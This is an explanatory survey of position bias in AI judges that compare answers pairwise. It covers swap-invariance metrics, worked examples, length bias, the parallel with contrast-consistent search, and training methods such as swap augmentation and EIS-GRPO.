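# Does an AI judge that ignores answer order judge fairly, or has it only learned a symmetry?

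## What is an AI judge, and what does swapping the answers test?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers written by people or other models. Researchers turned to AI judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and many questions put to chatbots have no single correct answer that a program could check. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied this practice and called it "LLM-as-a-judge", which became its usual name (an LLM is a large language model). They found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

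Many judges change their verdict when the two answers are swapped. Developers can train a judge to pick the same answer in both orders, but the judge may do so because that answer is better or only because it is longer.

Judges come in two main forms. A pointwise scorer reads one answer and gives it a score, so order cannot affect it. A pairwise judge reads two answers together and names the better one. A minimal prompt for a pairwise judge might look like this:

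> Question: Why does ice float on water?
>
> Answer A: Ice is less dense than liquid water, because freezing locks the molecules into an open lattice.
>
> Answer B: Ice is colder than water, and cold things rise.
>
> Which answer is better? Reply with A, B or tie.

Prompts used in practice are longer. Zheng and colleagues wrote theirs for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. Their prompt lists criteria such as relevance and depth, and asks for a short explanation before the verdict. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models to compare, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between two particular answers.

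Some leaderboards use an AI judge's pairwise verdicts to rank chatbots. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also describes judges that filter training data and judges that supply the feedback from which a new model learns. Some systems use a judge while they are running to pick the best of several draft responses. The effect of an unreliable verdict depends on how it is used. Errors in both directions can average out over thousands of comparisons on a leaderboard, but in training, the verdict on a single pair decides which of two answers the model learns to imitate.

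### What has to stay the same after a swap

An order swap shows the judge the same question and the same two answers in reverse order, so the quality of each answer stays the same. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, an open model. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first. Both times it explained that the preferred answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics, so the written explanation did not guard against the effect of order in this case.

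A judge that chooses the same answer in both orders is swap-invariant. The name can mislead because the printed label has to change. A judge that prefers the density explanation in the prompt above must reply A before the swap and B after it. If it replied A both times, it would have chosen a different answer after the swap. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) therefore translate each label back into the identity of the chosen answer before comparing the two runs, and they record a flip when the identities differ. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the same condition in terms of labels, requiring A to become B, B to become A, and a tie to remain a tie. Mathematically, the label is equivariant, meaning that it changes in step with the input, and the choice is invariant.

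### Ten pairs, worked through

Suppose a judge sees ten pairs of answers, X and Y, in both orders, and we know which answer in each pair is better. Label A always refers to the answer shown first, and label B to the answer shown second.

| Pair | Better answer | Label with X first | Label with Y first | Texts chosen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | A | B | X, X | right in both orders |
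| 2 | Y | B | A | Y, Y | right in both orders |
| 3 | X | A | B | X, X | right in both orders |
| 4 | Y | B | A | Y, Y | right in both orders |
| 5 | X | A | B | X, X | right in both orders |
| 6 | Y | A | B | X, X | wrong in both orders |
| 7 | X | A | A | X, Y | first place both times |
| 8 | Y | A | A | X, Y | first place both times |
| 9 | X | A | A | X, Y | first place both times |
| 10 | Y | B | B | Y, X | second place both times |

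Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same text in both orders, here six out of ten, or 60%. It is the sum of consistent accuracy, the share on which the judge is right in both orders (50%), and consistent error, the share on which it chooses the same wrong text twice (10%). The other four pairs are flips, where the judge chooses a different text after the swap. In three of them it chooses whichever text comes first, and in one it chooses whichever comes second, so its position bias, a systematic preference for one position, favours the first.

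Ordinary accuracy doesn't show most of this. On a flipping pair, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so the judge in the table is right in 14 of its 20 verdicts, or 70%. It would have scored 80% if every pair had shown the better answer first, and 60% if every pair had shown it second. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) faced this problem in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* when they reused data from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases in which the better answer always came first. They had to shuffle the order of the answers, because a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate.

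Consistent error is not rare, even outside toy examples. Shaik and colleagues tested four small open models on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. When swapping the answers did not change the verdict, the judges were right on 60 to 69% of pairs and wrong in both orders on the other 31 to 40%.

### Flipping often without leaning either way

How often a judge flips and which way it leans are separate quantities. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, measured both for 15 judges, on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks. Their position consistency is the consistency defined above. Their preference fairness captures direction. Let *p* be the number of pairs on which the judge takes the first place twice (primacy) and *r* the number on which it takes the second place twice (recency). Shi and colleagues weight each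 count by its share of the flips:

*r* × *r*/(*r* + *p*) − *p* × *p*/(*r* + *p*)

This simplifies to *r* − *p*, which they then rescale so that −1 means the judge always picks the first answer, +1 means it always picks the second, and 0 means it has no net preference. For the judge in the table, *r* − *p* is 1 − 3 = −2 out of a possible 10, which gives −0.2.

If only pair 9 changes, so that the judge picks whichever answer comes second in both orders, two flips favor the first position and two favor the second. They cancel, and preference fairness is exactly 0. Consistency is still 60%, because the winner still depends on the order in four of the ten pairs, and those four verdicts are as arbitrary as before.

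Judges of this kind exist. On MT-Bench, Shi and colleagues measured a consistency of 0.75 and a preference fairness of 0.02 for GPT-4-Turbo, which means it flipped on a quarter of the pairs but favoured neither position by much. Claude-3-Opus, at 0.70 and 0.22, flipped only slightly more often, but its scores imply roughly 26 flips towards the second position for every 4 towards the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a more lopsided result on summaries from the SummEval dataset, where Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on only one.

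A judge that doesn't consistently prefer one position can still change its verdict when the answers are swapped, because some pairs are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found that judges are more consistent when the gap in quality is larger. When the gap is small, even a slight effect of order can change the verdict, and the effect can favor different positions in different pairs. One flip therefore isn't enough to tell whether the judge generally prefers a position or reacted to the order of those two texts. The direction of the preference also varies with the task. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's position preference score was 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench. A score near zero on a mixed set of questions may be the result of opposite preferences on different questions canceling out.

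Other researchers measure direction by how far the first place's share of wins is from one half. The judge in the table gives the first place 12 of its 20 verdicts, a difference of 0.1. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report values from 0.002 to 0.192 across the 21 judges they tested in the spring of 2026. This measure also cannot detect flips that cancel out.

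### How often judges flip

Feng, Wang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs while building SAGE, a test suite for judges that needs no human labels (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). Llama3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. These rates include moves from a tie to a win as well as full reversals. All three models are small or inexpensive, but the preferences of the best performers in the wider study, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, were also unstable in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where a single model had written all the candidate answers.

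Results from 2026 differ widely. Ai and colleagues tested eight frontier judges, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that swapping the answers changed 31.40% of verdicts on average and 24.36% for the most consistent judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that the swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond those that change by chance. On the same test, the figure was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o. Newer models are probably part of the explanation, but the pairs of answers also differ. Ai and colleagues used *LLMAdBench*, where the two answers are nearly identical and differ mainly in where an advertisement appears, while Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was already labeled as better. An inconsistency rate depends on both the judge and the pairs, so it means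 little unless the pairs are described too.

Some kinds of current judge still have this problem. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text and cost far less to run. Swapping the answers changed up to 24% of their verdicts, although the prompt told them to ignore the order.

A judge may give a different verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt again, so the test has to separate these chance changes from those caused by the swap. Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat from the share that changed on the swap. Shaik and colleagues instead removed the randomness from their judges' output and checked the result on 100 pairs. Repeating the prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and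 47, depending on the judge. Without such a control, the two causes can't be told apart. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the majority, but the order of the answers varied at random between repeats, so the figure may include position bias as well as noise.

### Judging twice and calling disagreement a tie

The usual remedy, from Zheng and colleagues, is to run the judge in both orders and declare a winner only if the same answer wins twice. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie. Li and colleagues report that developers have widely adopted this procedure, including to produce the feedback that trains other models.

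In the table, the rule yields five correct winners, one wrong winner and four ties. The judge scores 70% if a tie earns half a point, the same as its average over single verdicts, and 50% if a tie earns nothing. Whether the rule appears to help depends on whether the reference labels contain ties. MT-Bench's human labels do. Soumik (2026), in a study also titled *Judging the Judges*, found that the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with those labels by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain did not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

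The rule doubles the computation. *JudgeLM* (2023), which presents a judge trained on both orders of each pair, dismisses the rule as a compromise that does not make the judge more reliable, and Shi and colleagues hold that it does not mitigate position bias. The judge is indeed as sensitive to order as before, but the rule guarantees that order does not affect the final result, which may be all that matters for a leaderboard. The rule cannot catch the error in pair 6, where the judge makes the same mistake in both orders.

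Zheng and colleagues mention assigning the answers' positions at random, which takes less computation than judging both orders. Over many comparisons, this evens out a consistent preference for one position, but that preference can still affect any single verdict. When a model returns probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues average them over the two orders. This keeps information that is lost by declaring a tie, and in their tests it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

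### Three meanings of "fair"

A judge may be fair in the sense that the same text wins wherever it is placed. An order swap tests this property. Preference fairness, as Shi and colleagues define it, is a weaker requirement, since the judge with two flips each way satisfies it perfectly.

A stronger requirement is that the judge ignore all surface features, such as order, length, formatting or tone, which should not decide the verdict when the answers are equally good. A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass every order swap, because that answer is still longer after it moves.

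Fairness can also mean judging quality correctly, which takes knowledge and reasoning as well as impartiality. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas. Bananas therefore cost the most, but both candidate answers called that conclusion false. GPT-4 judged both answers accurate and preferred the one with the clearer explanation, although it solved the puzzle correctly on its own. Swapping two wrong answers cannot reveal this kind of error.

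## What does swap invariance guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Swap invariance guarantees that an answer does not win or lose because of its position. The judge may still prefer an answer for any other reason. A little algebra makes this exact by separating the effect of position on a verdict from the effect of the two texts.

### The position part and the content part

A judge that returns probabilities gives the answer shown first some probability *P* of being the better one. The log-odds of that answer are ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). They are zero when the judge is undecided, positive when it favours the first answer and negative when it favours the second. Let *s*(*x*, *y*) be the log-odds when *x* comes first and *y* second, and *s*(*y*, *x*) the log-odds after the swap, when *y* comes first. Now define

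*p* = [*s*(*x*, *y*) + *s*(*y*, *x*)] / 2

*d* = [*s*(*x*, *y*) − *s*(*y*, *x*)] / 2

The position part, *p*, is the support either answer receives for coming first. The content part, *d*, is the support *x* receives over *y* in either order. Adding the two definitions gives *s*(*x*, *y*) = *p* + *d*, and subtracting the second from the first gives *s*(*y*, *x*) = *p* − *d*.

The judge chooses *x* if *p* + *d* > 0 when *x* comes first, and if *p* − *d* < 0 when *y* comes first. So *x* wins in both orders when *d* > |*p*|, and *y* wins in both when *d* < −|*p*|. The two verdicts therefore agree whenever |*d*| > |*p*|. When |*p*| is larger, the judge chooses the first answer in both orders if *p* is positive, and the second if *p* is negative.

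A judge can thus pass the swap test on every pair and still have a position part, as long as the content part is larger each time. The position part would show on a closer pair, and most clearly on a pair of identical answers, where *d* is zero and any preference comes from position. Under perfect invariance, the swap leaves each answer's probability of winning unchanged, so *p* = 0 on every pair.

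*BayesJudge* proves the same result for a judge with one fixed position bias. It measures the log-odds of the same answer in both orders, so in that paper the sum of the two gives the content part and the difference gives the position part. If the judge sees only one order, a strong preference for *x* may be due to *x* or to its position, and it is impossible to tell which.

The content part includes more than quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's log-odds as the sum of four terms: the difference in quality, a bonus for the answer shown first, the difference in length, and a bonus for answers from the judge's own model family. When the answers trade places, the quality, length and family terms change sign, because an advantage of the first answer becomes an advantage of the second. The position term keeps its sign. In this model, *p* is the position term and *d*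 contains the other three.

Removing *p* still helps considerably. When Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 65,208 judgments from four datasets, the position term alone reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14 to 23%. Accounting for position also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to the top of the MT-Bench ranking, where human votes put it. A length term alone reduced the error by 1% at most. Length may matter more than this small gain suggests, because the model could include a habitually wordy chatbot's length advantage in its quality score.

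### A pair that consistency makes worse

Suppose a judge compares a longer answer with a shorter one. The longer answer is worse by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, but the judge adds 0.8 for length, so the content part favours the longer answer by 0.3. The judge also adds 0.6 to whichever answer comes first.

With the longer answer first, the log-odds of picking the first answer are 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the judge picks the longer answer 71% of the time. With the shorter answer first, the log-odds are −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3, so it picks the shorter answer 57% of the time. If the judge always chooses the more probable answer, it picks the first answer both times and is right in one of the two orders.

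Now suppose training removes the place term and changes nothing else. The log-odds are 0.3 with the longer answer first and −0.3 with the shorter answer first, so the judge picks the longer, worse answer both times. On this pair, consistency rises from 0% to 100% and accuracy falls from 50% to 0%.

The result depends on how much worse the longer answer is:

| Quality deficit of the longer answer | Content part for the longer answer | Verdicts with the place term | Verdicts without it |
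|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.7 | wrong in both orders | wrong in both orders |
| 0.5 | +0.3 | first place both times | wrong in both orders |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | first place both times | right in both orders |
| 1.5 | −0.7 | right in both orders | right in both orders |

Removing the place term changes only the verdicts that used to flip when the answers were swapped, and each of those now follows the sign of *d*. Here that sign is wrong whenever the longer answer is worse by less than 0.8, the size of the length bonus. Real training can also change *d*, so we have to count a trained judge's consistent errors rather than deduce them.

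Averaging the two orders has the same effect without any training. The log-odds in favour of *x* are *s*(*x*, *y*) when it comes first and −*s*(*y*, *x*) when it comes second, and their average is exactly *d*. In the example, the longer answer's log-odds are 0.9 in one order and −0.3 in the other. The average is 0.3, so the longer answer wins even though it is worse. Under the older rule, which counts a disagreement between the two orders as a tie, neither answer would have won.

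Developers often average probabilities instead of log-odds, which gives the same winner but a weaker preference. The longer answer's 71% and 43% chances of winning average to 57%, or log-odds of about 0.27 instead of 0.3. Liu and colleagues show that for answers close in quality, averaging probabilities shrinks the preference by a factor of about 1 − *D*², where *D* is the judge's probability of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its probability of picking the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has *D* = 0.8, so its averaged preference is only 36% as sensitive to small differences in quality as it would be without position bias. In one of their datasets, averaging left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of the sensitivity they estimated after modelling position, although the median for 15 judges was 93%. Anyone who weights judges by sensitivity could therefore discard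 a discerning judge because of its position bias. Averaging shrinks the whole of *d*, so length still accounts for the same share of the preference.

### Rules that pass every swap

The simplest judge with no position part always picks the longer answer, which requires no understanding of either text. Its log-odds are a constant times the difference between the first answer's length and the second's. Swapping the answers changes only the sign, so *p* is zero on every pair.

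A judge can ignore answer order, consider only length, and still agree with human preferences fairly often. The documentation of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, compares several judges with human preferences on about 650 instructions, each with four human annotations. A baseline named "longest", which always prefers the longer answer, agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time. A single human annotator agrees with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time, and the project's own GPT-4 judge reaches 69.2%. Repeated verdicts, with answer order randomized each time, vary by 34.3% between humans, 14.6% for the GPT-4 judge, and 0.0% for "longest", which makes it the most stable judge in the comparison.

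When the verdicts are combined into a ranking of chatbots, the GPT-4 judge's ranking has a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, while the ranking by length has a correlation of only 0.27. Neither figure is precise, because only nine chatbots were ranked. The difference is much smaller when measured by agreement on individual pairs.

Always preferring the shorter answer is just as consistent as always preferring the longer one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that the shorter-answer rule gives the correct label on 59.7% of pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for the reward models used in training. The builders of RewardBench had tried to control for length, but according to Chen and colleagues, the control reversed the usual advantage of long answers instead of removing it. Two judges can therefore disagree on every pair of unequal length,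 yet both pass every order swap and each score about 60% on a suitable benchmark.

Pointwise scorers are further examples. If a scorer gives each answer a number *r*, it compares two answers by computing *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*). A swap reverses the sign of this difference whatever *r* measures, so *p* is zero whether the scorer rewards correctness or counts exclamation marks. The invariance comes from the format, so it is no evidence of what the scorer rewards, and real pointwise scorers have measured biases despite it. Swap invariance is a weaker condition than pointwise scoring because it allows cyclic preferences, which pointwise scores rule out. A pairwise judge can prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, each time in both orders, and so fail to produce a ranking.

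A judge that declares every pair a tie is also swap-invariant. Chen and colleagues describe the general problem. They measure how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that should not matter, and how often it changes its verdict after an edit that should. They prove that any combination of the two rates is possible, so a perfectly stable judge may still miss every edit that should change its verdict. They prove this by constructing a judge that responds to the two kinds of edit independently.

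They also measured both rates in seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or format. Others made the claim stronger or broader, for example by deleting "may" or by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins. Three human annotators checked which edits mattered. They set the decision thresholds so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The best judge reached 56.1%. None of the edits swapped the answer order, so the figures do not describe swap-trained judges in particular, but they show that high stability and low sensitivity can occur together.

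A judge can give consistent verdicts on repeated prompts and still be biased by answer order. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that the two with the strongest position biases, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts when shown the same pairs again (a reliability of at least 0.95). Repeating a prompt cannot reveal a bias toward the first answer because the order stays the same, just as swapping the answers cannot reveal a bias toward longer ones.

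None of this proves that real judges put much weight on length. Norman and colleagues measured correlations below 0.011 between length differences and verdicts. Not every effect of length is an error, either, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide a preference into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and a part that does, which they describe as the amount of information. Dividing the content part this way requires comparisons in which length varies separately from the rest of the answer, which an order swap never provides.

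### The parallel with contrast-consistent search

Research on whether language models have internal knowledge of what is true ran into the same difficulty. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to extract that knowledge without labels and without relying on what the model writes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activations for each version and returns a probability that the version is true. If these probabilities are *q*⁺ for "Yes" and *q*⁻ for "No", training minimises

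[*q*⁺ − (1 − *q*⁻)]² + min(*q*⁺, *q*⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues answer a question by averaging *q*⁺ and 1 − *q*⁻.

The formula applies to a pairwise judge almost unchanged. Let *q*⁺ be the probability that the first answer wins when *x* comes first, and *q*⁻ the probability that the first answer wins when *y* comes first. The consistency term is zero exactly when *p* = 0, and the final average is taken over both orders.

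Burns and colleagues hoped that consistency would identify truth, because few other features inside a language model were likely to satisfy it. Early results were encouraging, with their method, CCS, averaging 71.2% accuracy against 67.2% for asking the models directly with calibrated prompts. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude one model that had trained on most of the test datasets.

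Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula gave no basis for the hope. If *h* is any feature that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, however irrelevant, a probe can return *q*⁺ = *h* and *q*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The consistency term is then [*h* − *h*]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the other term is 0 too, and the probe reaches the lowest possible loss. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be replaced by another that has the same loss but sorts the questions in any other chosen way.

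A judge that ignores order is therefore perfectly consistent, whatever rule it uses to name a winner. Ten pairs of answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of winners. A judge could produce any of these lists and pass all ten swaps, but only one list is correct for every pair. The list that is wrong for every pair also passes, because reversing the sign of *d* on every pair leaves *p* at zero. CCS has the same ambiguity, because its loss does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

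The theorems show only that these solutions exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which solution training would find. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, again assigned at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes trained with labels worked well in every experiment, so the activations still contained information about sentiment, but the unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent.

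Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same pattern across a wider range of methods. Adding a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods sorted by political leaning even when prompted about factual correctness. This suggests that when several rules satisfy a consistency condition, a judge learns whichever is most salient to the model, which could be based on quality but could also be based on length or a confident tone.

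### What correct labels change

The parallel no longer holds once training also uses correct labels. CCS uses none, but a developer who trains a judge on both orders of a labelled pair teaches it which answer should win, as well as that the winner should stay the same. The always-longest judge has no consistency loss, but it is wrong on every training pair where the shorter answer is labelled better. Farquhar and colleagues' result therefore shows only that the swap doesn't prevent judges from learning arbitrary rules, not that swap-trained judges do learn them.

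The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two cases. They trained preference judges with no external labels. One of their conditions was that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, which is the order-swap condition. They combined it with a search for labels that a pretrained model could predict from one another, on the theory that such labels reflect a single concept. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, judges trained this way did better than judges trained on crowdworkers' labels.

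Wen and colleagues then built a task that the method could not solve. They imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun, and paired poems so that only the preferred one contained the word "sun". They asked the judge only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun and the consistency condition contains no information about the reader. The success on Alpaca shows that human labels are not always needed when a model already has a suitable concept of helpfulness. In both tasks, though, the criterion did not come from the symmetry.

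A defender of swap training can accept all this and reply that invariance was meant only as a necessary condition for fairness. That is right, because if one answer is better, a judge that changes its choice when the answers are swapped is wrong in one of the two orders. If the answers are equally good and the judge can't declare a tie, it should give each a probability of one half in either order, which also requires *p* = 0. Invariance removes one source of error, but the judge still needs labels to learn which answer is better.

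How well a judge learns to assess quality depends on the labels. If the longer answer is the better one in every training pair, a judge that picks the longer answer and a judge that picks the better one fit the data equally well, and adding swapped copies does not distinguish them. The labels can also be biased. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors only on surface properties such as length, punctuation and formatting. These predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench and 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%. On a set whose labels depended on how each text had been generated, they reproduced 99.6%. A judge trained on that last set could be perfectly accurate and perfectly swap-invariant without assessing quality.

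The high figure for MT-Bench surprised Chen and colleagues, who had expected human votes to be harder to predict from surface properties than labels that follow from how the answers were produced. Either their account of which labels are predictable is incomplete, or people's votes on this task mostly reflect a preference for longer answers, and they could not tell which. The *AlpacaEval* documentation gives some support to the second explanation. Its human annotators preferred the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths differed clearly, and it advises against using judges that do so more than about 70% of the time.

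Adding more judges does not remove the need for outside information. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, point out that judges often share a bias toward verbosity or a certain style, so a majority vote can reinforce the error. Their statistical method separates the influences the judges share, and it reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. But the method also needs a way to identify which shared influence is quality, and by default it uses the strongest one. Where that assumption is doubtful, they suggest alternatives such as using a small set of answers rated by people.

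For a single judge, the most useful labels are on pairs where quality favors one answer and a surface feature favors the other. In *AlpacaEval*, the longer answer loses the human vote on 37.8% of pairs, and a judge that follows length alone disagrees with the voters only on those pairs.

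## How are judges trained to ignore order?

Training methods differ in how closely they link the two orders of a labelled pair. The loosest method shows the judge each pair once, with the better answer first half the time. Swap augmentation includes both orders as separate examples. The tightest methods use reinforcement learning and compare or score the judge's verdicts on both orders together. Developers can also correct the judge's output without changing the judge, or change the model so that it has no information about which answer came first.

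### Balancing the labels

If the better answer comes first in 70% of the training pairs, a judge can be right 70% of the time by always picking the first answer, so training teaches it to prefer the first position. Balancing the labels, so that the better answer comes first in half the pairs, removes this shortcut. But each pair still appears in only one order, so the judge never has to pick the same answer when the order is swapped.

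Training on balanced labels does not always make a judge more consistent. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge model, and a balanced set of about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to maths and logic questions. Training the judge to imitate a larger model's written judgments of these pairs lowered its consistency on JudgeBench from 68.9% to 62.9%. Using balanced pairs for reinforcement learning instead raised it to 73.4%.

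*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents Rubric-ARM, a judge trained with a similarly loose method. Its developers randomise the order of the answers while collecting rewards. They tested it by reversing every pair in a benchmark at once. RRM-7B, a rival judge, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following test in one order and 29.6 in the other, while Rubric-ARM's scores stayed stable. This test is easier to pass than one that checks each pair separately, because changed verdicts on different pairs can cancel out in the total score.

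### Putting both orders in the data

*JudgeLM* is the usual reference for swap augmentation, although Xu and colleagues also credit Auto-J, another judge model from 2023, with training on both orders. JudgeLM's developers asked GPT-4 to score 100,000 pairs of answers and explain the scores, then trained smaller models to reproduce its judgments. To make a swapped copy, they switched the order of the answers and of their scores, and renumbered the answers in the explanation, so that the same answer wins under a different label.

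One test of swap augmentation used a model with 7 billion parameters and 3,500 training examples. Consistency rose from 73.5% to 78.9%, and agreement with GPT-4 rose from 75.9% to 76.5%. The share of pairs in which the judge favoured whichever answer came first, in both orders, fell from 19.8% to 15.3%, so most of the position bias remained. Training on 10,000 examples without swap augmentation, instead of 3,500, raised consistency almost as much, to 78.3%, and raised agreement more, to 78.9%. Some of the benefit of swap augmentation may therefore come from having more examples.

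Swap augmentation also depends on the verdicts it copies. On JudgeLM's test pairs, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 85.8% of the time. If its training labels were similar, about one in seven depended on the order in which GPT-4 was shown the answers, and the swapped copy trained the smaller model to repeat that verdict in the other order too. The largest JudgeLM model, trained with swap augmentation and two other techniques, reached 91.4% consistency. A judge can thus become more consistent than its teacher by learning to repeat the teacher's order-dependent verdicts in both orders.

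Xu and colleagues point out another limitation of swap augmentation. The training algorithm treats the two copies as unrelated examples, so the judge receives no extra penalty for contradicting itself.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of the methods that do link the orders build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying examples. For a judge, one round works like this:

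1. The judge reads a pair and writes several verdicts, usually with reasoning. Its output is partly random, so the verdicts can differ.
2. A rule scores each verdict, for example 1 if it names the better answer and 0 if it does not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. This gives each verdict's advantage.
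4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that verdicts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and discourages large departures from the original model.

Suppose 12 of 16 verdicts are right. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If all 16 verdicts have the same score, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

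This makes a strongly biased judge hard to correct. A judge that always picks the first answer gets all 16 verdicts right when the better answer comes first and all 16 wrong when it comes second. If the algorithm treats the two orders as separate groups, neither group contains any variation, so plain GRPO cannot correct this most extreme form of position bias even when the data include both orders. Real judges vary enough for GRPO to learn something, but the training signal weakens as the bias grows.

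### EIS-GRPO: comparing verdicts across orders

Xu and colleagues designed equivalent initial state GRPO (EIS-GRPO) to link the two orders of each answer pair. The "initial state" is the prompt, and the two orders are equivalent prompts because they contain the same information. The judge writes 16 verdicts for each order. The total of 32 per pair is the same as in their plain GRPO runs, so the method adds no training time.

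Each verdict's advantage is the sum of two terms. If *R* is the verdict's score, then

advantage = (*R* − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (*R* − mean of its 16) / (standard deviation of its 16)

The left-hand term compares the verdict with those from both orders, and the right-hand term compares it only with verdicts from its own order. A correct verdict scores 1 and an incorrect one 0. A separate format score adds 0.5 if the judge follows the required layout and subtracts 0.5 otherwise.

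Suppose the judge is right in 12 of 16 verdicts when the better answer comes first, but only 4 of 16 when it comes second. If every verdict follows the layout, the format score cancels out and the advantages are:

| Place of the better answer | Verdict | Within its order | Across both orders | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | right | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
| First | wrong | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
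| Second | right | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
| Second | wrong | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

The algorithm gives the most credit to right verdicts in the order where the judge usually fails. The term across both orders also helps correct a judge that always picks the first answer. Its 16 right verdicts now have an advantage of +1 and its 16 wrong ones have −1, so training makes it less likely to reply A when the better answer is B.

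EIS-GRPO rewards correct verdicts and has no separate reward for giving the same verdict in both orders. If the judge becomes accurate, it also becomes consistent, because whenever swapping the answers flips its verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge that is right in 95% of its verdicts over both orders can flip on at most 10% of pairs. At 70% accuracy the limit is 60%, so rewarding correctness alone guarantees much less consistency on hard questions.

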